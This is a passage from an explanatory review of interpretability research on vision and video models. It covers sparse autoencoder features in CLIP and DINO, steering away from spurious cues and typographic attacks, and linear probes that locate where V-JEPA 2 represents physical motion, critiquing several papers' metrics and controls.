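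*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another paper that Joseph co-authored, suggests that sparsity may be the wrong assumption. The researchers trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, a later version of DINO, and found that the model's representations were partly dense. They propose that a token is a blend of prototypes, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colors, instead of a sum of a few independent directions. On this view, an SAE might need hundreds of features because its formula doesn't fit the structure it is approximating.

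### Whether the features are useful units

A dense code is harder for people to read, but its features may still be better units of analysis than neurons. Kim and colleagues tested this with their own Top-K SAEs on a plain ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged whether features and neurons were interpretable, without knowing which was which. Both groups rated features higher in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where features often represented abstract things such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

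These ratings are open to Joseph's earlier objection to studies relying on the images that activate a unit most strongly. A second experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem. They built circuits from either features or neurons and measured how much of the model's score for the correct category the circuits preserved, averaged over different circuit sizes. Feature circuits preserved 94% in the plain ViT, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP. The best neuron circuits preserved 61%, 43% and 32%, and randomly chosen features preserved about 30%.

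### Do reconstructions improve the model?

The toolkit paper's other surprising result is that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss. A reconstruction discards information, so it would normally do some harm. The loss here is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct category, averaged over many images. Its unit is the nat. The usual measure of an SAE's quality is the share of the loss it recovers:

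(*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>SAE</sub>) / (*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>original</sub>)

*L*<sub>original</sub> is the unmodified model's loss, *L*<sub>SAE</sub> is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The Top-K SAE for the CLS token in layer 11 gives

(6.9086 − 6.7578) / (6.9086 − 6.7622) = 103%

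The score is above 100% because the loss fell by 0.0044 nats. However, a model that gives all 1,000 categories the same probability has a loss of ln 1000 = 6.908 nats. The intact CLIP model's loss is only 0.146 nats lower, although it classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly.

The likely reason is a missing scale factor. CLIP compares an image with each caption by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, and normally multiplies the result by about 100 before converting it to probabilities. Without that step, the probabilities are almost equal and the loss is approximately

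ln 1000 − (similarity to the correct caption − average similarity to all captions)

A loss of 6.762 would then mean that the correct caption scores about 0.146 above the average, a plausible gap between raw CLIP similarities. Multiplying the similarities by 100 would widen that gap to 14.6, enough for a confident prediction.

Other results in the steering paper support this inference but don't prove it. The appendix lists a loss of 3.41 for the same type of CLIP model in the vanilla SAE table and 6.762 in the Top-K SAE table. In the vanilla table, replacing one layer's MLP output with zeros raises the loss to 16.3. With 1,000 categories, unscaled similarities can't produce a loss above about 8.9, so that evaluation must have used a larger scale. In all 24 rows of the vanilla table, the reconstruction increased the loss, by as much as 1.1 nats in layer 1 and by at most 0.13 nats in the other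 layers. These SAEs read MLP outputs in the first six layers, so their results don't directly test the layer 11 result, but they show no general improvement.

In the Top-K table, the loss with the reconstruction equals the original loss to three decimal places for every layer listed, and the model's output matches the original perfectly. Yet some of these SAEs leave 32% of the variance unexplained. The evaluation may never have passed the reconstructions on to the rest of the model. Stevinson worked on improving the SAE evaluation workflow around the start of 2025, so different tables may come from different versions of the code.

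If the similarities were unscaled, a lower loss means that the correct caption's similarity to the image rose relative to the average for all captions. This can happen without better classification, which depends on whether the correct caption scores higher than every other caption. For example, an SAE could raise the correct caption's score relative to the average but remove the details that separate two breeds of dog. Accuracy before and after the replacement would be a more useful measure.

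The toolkit paper's most dramatic figure, 135.77% of the loss recovered, is its least informative. Replacing the activation with zeros at that point in the model raised the loss by only about 0.006 nats, so the improvement beyond full recovery was around 0.002 nats. It looks large because it is divided by such a small number.

DINO gives a cleaner test because its losses span more than 5 nats. Reconstructions lowered the loss in five of its twelve layers, by at most about 0.016 nats, or roughly 0.3% of the range. This effect could be real, since an SAE trained on ImageNet may discard variation unrelated to ImageNet's categories and so make classification slightly easier. Evaluating the same SAEs on other images would show whether the gain depends on the match between training and test data. For now, the DINO results mainly show that good reconstructions do little harm.

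*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which Joseph also co-authored, builds sparsity into CLIP's training. The model's own representations are sparse, so there is no separate SAE to introduce reconstruction errors. The researchers report that these representations are more interpretable than an SAE's and that the model still performs well. Because the approach requires training a new model, it can't explain the CLIP models that people already use.

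## Steering CLIP and finding motion in video models

Joseph and colleagues tested which SAE features change CLIP's answers by artificially turning them up. They compared CLIP's vector for each image with the text vectors of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities. They then ran the image again with one feature set to a strength of 150 on every patch; higher values made no further difference.

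If *P*(*v*) is the probability of word *v* before the change and *P̃*(*v*) the probability after it, the feature's steerability is the average over images of

Σ<sub>v</sub> (*P̃*(*v*) − *P*(*v*))²

A feature scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word. If the original probabilities were all small, spreading the probability evenly over *n* words gives a score of *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*, so a score of 0.10 corresponds to an even spread over ten words.

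In a sample of 12,000 layer-11 features, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10. About 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved practically all the probability to a single word. An "apache" feature spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". The score doesn't measure meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can score as high as one that promotes two synonyms.

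Layer 11 is CLIP's last layer, which limits what this test can show. Only a LayerNorm and a linear projection come after it, and at a strength of 150 the feature's direction probably outweighs the image's contribution, which would explain why higher values change nothing. The test is then close to a logit lens applied to the feature itself. It shows which words the direction points toward, but not whether CLIP relies on the feature at ordinary strengths.

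Joseph and colleagues also compared features with neurons, sampling a quarter of each in layer 11. The features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. But the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the samples contained some 12,000 features and only 192 neurons. Per unit, the neurons did better, reaching one word for every four neurons, compared with one for every 22 features. This measure is a little unfair to the features, since a larger sample will contain more duplicates. Testing 12,000 random directions would show how much of the features' coverage comes from their number alone.

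### Suppressing hair color and backgrounds

A more practical use of steering is to stop a model from relying on a spurious cue, such as blond hair when CLIP classifies gender in CelebA portraits, or the background when it tells waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset.

The researchers split the training images by whether the cue was present. They selected every feature whose average activation was at least τ higher with the cue than without it, then set those features to zero, one layer at a time. They chose the threshold τ on validation images under two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best results on both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue that CLIP handles worst. Under the relaxed rule, they let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4% to help the worst group. As a control, they applied the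 same procedure to CLIP's neurons.

The best worst-group accuracies in any layer were:

| Dataset | CLIP unchanged | Neurons, strict | SAE, strict | Neurons, relaxed | SAE, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78% | 78.89% | 81.11% | 80.56% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds | 22.43% | 22.43% | 24.61% | 22.43% | 36.6% |

The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but the percentages fit groups of 180 images for CelebA and 642 for Waterbirds. If those are the sizes, the strict gains are 6 images for CelebA and 14 for Waterbirds, and the relaxed gains are 16 and 91.

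The CelebA figure is the best of nearly sixty combinations of layer and SAE, apparently picked by test score, so it probably overstates how well the method works. But none of those combinations lowered worst-group accuracy under the strict rule, which is better evidence for the method than the size of the best gain.

The Waterbirds result is more fragile. Under the strict rule, only vanilla SAEs helped the worst group, and SAEs trained on Waterbirds made no difference in any layer. The paper's main table lists 24.61% accuracy for the worst group next to an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the two numbers come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 24.61% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, barely above the original 68.81%. Even 36.6% is worse than random guessing between two classes, so CLIP was probably still relying on the background in most of these pictures.

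Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other information, while localized features such as hair are easiest to separate in later layers. The best layers were 2 and 5 for Waterbirds and 7 to 9 for CelebA, which fits this explanation. But under the strict rule on CelebA, layer 11 came within one image of the best result.

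### Misleading words on pictures

CLIP responds to text in images, so writing "tiger" on a photograph may be enough to make it classify the photograph as a tiger. To find the features responsible for these typographic attacks, the researchers compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with copies that had words added. They then included features with directions similar to those already selected, which gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting these features to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

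The leading defense at the time came from Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. It inserts a learned token before each category name on the text side of CLIP. They also built RTA-100, a benchmark with photographs of objects wearing wrong labels, such as a frisbee with a tag reading "pen". The share of images classified correctly was:

| Defense | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
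|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The SAE alone beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, and by only about one image, since *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) puts the dataset at 110 images. The results from combining the two methods are stronger evidence for the SAE. The combination matches Defense-Prefix alone on RTA-100 and beats it on the other two datasets, by roughly nine of 171 images on the Materzyńska set. The methods are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes only the text encoder and the SAE changes only the image encoder. The paper reports no control with random features or neurons for this task.

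*Dyslexify* (2025) later examined an earlier stage of CLIP's computation. It used linear probes to show that information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the model's layers, and that attention heads add it to the CLS token. Its defense therefore removes the contributions of selected heads to that token.

### Would a simpler method do as well?

The controls in the steering paper are fairly weak. Zeroing random SAE features had almost no effect on CelebA or Waterbirds, but that was likely regardless of what the selected features did, because most features are inactive on any given image. Neurons are also a weak baseline, because CLIP need not store hair color in individual neurons. The SAE method already needs images labeled for the cue. Joseph and colleagues could have used the same labels to find a direction to remove, either by training a linear classifier or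 by subtracting the average activation without the cue from the average with it, but they tried neither.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared such methods on CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, another model trained on images and text. If *h* is an image's final vector and *v* a concept's direction, scaled to length one, they removed the concept by computing

*h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

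One test removed 39 facial attributes from CelebA images, one at a time, while a classifier predicted gender. On DINOv2, a linear support vector machine detected the attributes with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The best SAE method scored 0.85. Removing the support vector machine's direction lowered gender accuracy on images without the attribute by only 0.02 percentage points. The SAE methods lowered it by 0.01 to 16.2 points, and the plain difference of averages lowered it by 15.3. How the direction was chosen therefore mattered more than whether an SAE was involved. The benchmark changes only the final vector and doesn't include worst-group accuracy, so its results don't establish whether a linear direction would have matched the SAE's 81.11% in CLIP's middle layers.

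SAEs may have more of an advantage when labels are unreliable. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) retrieved similar images for each test image, divided them into two groups by CLIP's predicted labels, and steered along the difference between the groups, using either SAE features or plain CLIP vectors. SAE features gave higher accuracy in four of six settings, by 3 to 5 points in the two that used bird species and by less than 0.2 points in the other two. With true labels, plain CLIP vectors were more accurate on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by 7 points with one CLIP model and 2.5 with another.

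A more basic doubt is whether training the dictionary matters as much as its size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs for language models with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. The best of these scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). An appendix extends the comparison to the released CLIP SAEs, which are not always clearly different from random ones. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, since some of its tens of thousands of directions will be useful by chance.

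### Where physics becomes readable

Joseph's research at Meta turned to what video models represent about motion. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine learning conference ICML, studies V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both models train on videos with parts hidden. V-JEPA 2 predicts a representation of the missing parts, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs their pixels. The paper doesn't mention Prisma.

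The researchers averaged each layer's activations over all tokens and trained linear probes to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. The videos came from IntPhys, a benchmark of matched pairs that differ at a single frame, where an object might vanish or a cube turn into a cone. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until about a third of the way through the network. It then jumped to between 85% and 95%, peaked in the middle layers and declined toward the output. The researchers call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

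A probe for detecting shuffled frames showed a similar jump, but probes for counting objects, classifying ImageNet photographs and recognizing actions did not, so depth alone doesn't explain it. The two affected tasks both require following events over time.

To separate the components of motion, the researchers simulated a ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could read its speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the emergence zone onward. Early layers contain signals about direction, but these are tied to particular places in the frame. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, this changes between layers 7 and 8. After that, a probe can read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame works much better on the other half than in earlier layers.

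### Shared attention, separate representations

Cognitive scientists disagree about whether people judge physical events with something like a physics engine, which reuses a few variables, or with separate rules for separate tasks. A video model that worked like a physics engine might compute an object's direction of motion once and reuse it to judge whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues found no sign of this reuse. The motion probes and the possible-or-impossible probes used directions in activation space that were 69° to 83° apart on average, where 90° means no overlap.

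The overlap was also about what chance would produce. A subspace with 128 of the model's 1,024 dimensions should contain 12.5% of an unrelated vector, and the researchers measured 12% to 13% for direction subspaces of that size. This is good evidence against extensive sharing, but the motion probes were trained on videos of the simulated ball and the others on IntPhys, so the probes could also differ because the videos do. A stronger test would delete the direction subspace from the IntPhys activations and retrain the possible-or-impossible probe.

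The two abilities may still depend on the same mechanism. Attention heads that focus on nearby patches and moments appear in the emergence zone, so the researchers blocked short-range attention there and measured what they could still decode with the probes. Spatial distances are in patches, and each time step covers two frames. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Attention blocked | Direction (*R*²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
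|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention across time reduced accuracy on the possible-or-impossible task almost to chance but left direction mostly readable. The combined condition made direction almost unreadable but left some ability to spot impossible events. ImageNet accuracy changed little, so the damage was fairly specific to tasks involving time. The opposite patterns suggest that the two tasks use this attention in different ways, so "shared mechanism" is a loose description.

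Calling the time condition "local" is also a stretch. A clip has only eight time steps, so blocking everything within three steps of a token removes at least half the clip. Blocking a single step on either side lowered the possible-or-impossible score only from 78.3% to 76.4%. The published results also don't include the same blocking in layers outside the zone, a comparison that would show whether those heads are special.

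### Steering a decoded direction

The researchers then tried to change the direction of motion represented in V-JEPA 2. They trained a probe to detect direction, removed the part of the activations it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until new probes stopped working. They could then adjust the activations so that all the working probes output a chosen angle.

Adjusting a single probe's directions left an average error of more than 80° from the target. Adjusting the directions of all the probes at layer 8 reduced it to less than 0.5°. That figure was probably measured with the same probes used to design the adjustment. In a stricter test, the researchers built the adjustment from 240 videos and tested it on 103 others with a separately trained probe. The error fell from 82.9° to 11.9° with 20 probes, and stayed above 50° with five or fewer. Each probe uses two dimensions,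 one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, so the 20-probe adjustment took about 40 dimensions.

The ICML abstract of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* describes this as "orders of magnitude more" than steering a language model requires. But the experiment changed only what a probe decoded from the activations, whereas steering CLIP changed the model's own output. A probe can draw on many redundant copies of the same information, so if an intervention changes one copy, the others still indicate the old direction. The rest of V-JEPA 2 might use only a few of those copies. A better test would be to feed the altered activations to the model's predictor and check whether it predicts a different position for the ball.

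A later paper, Alam's *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), seems to contradict this result. Alam reports steering a video model's physical judgments with a single probe vector, but used a smaller model, VideoMAE-base, and steered the judgment of whether a video was physically possible, not the direction of motion. The method also largely guarantees success, because adding α*w*/‖*w*‖ to the activation *h* raises the probe's score, *w* · *h* + *b*, by exactly α‖*w*‖. With strong enough steering, the probe labeled all 72 test videos impossible, although half were possible.

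Alam also found that adding the vector in layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and concluded that physical knowledge is localized in earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, so changes in later layers could not have affected its output. The probe's accuracy was 69.8% in layer 0 and 70.1% in layer 5, so this model shows no sudden emergence either. The experiment doesn't contradict the finding about direction.

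*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) comes closer to the missing test because it uses video generators, where a successful intervention is visible on screen. The researchers pushed activations along a probe's direction for rightward motion and checked whether the generated ball changed course. The ball changed course only when the direction had a separate vector for each token. A single vector, averaged over tokens and applied everywhere, failed, and pushing harder mostly smeared or shifted the whole picture. Joseph and colleagues built their steering from averaged activations, so some of the difficulty they attribute to the number of dimensions may come from losing information about the ball's position.
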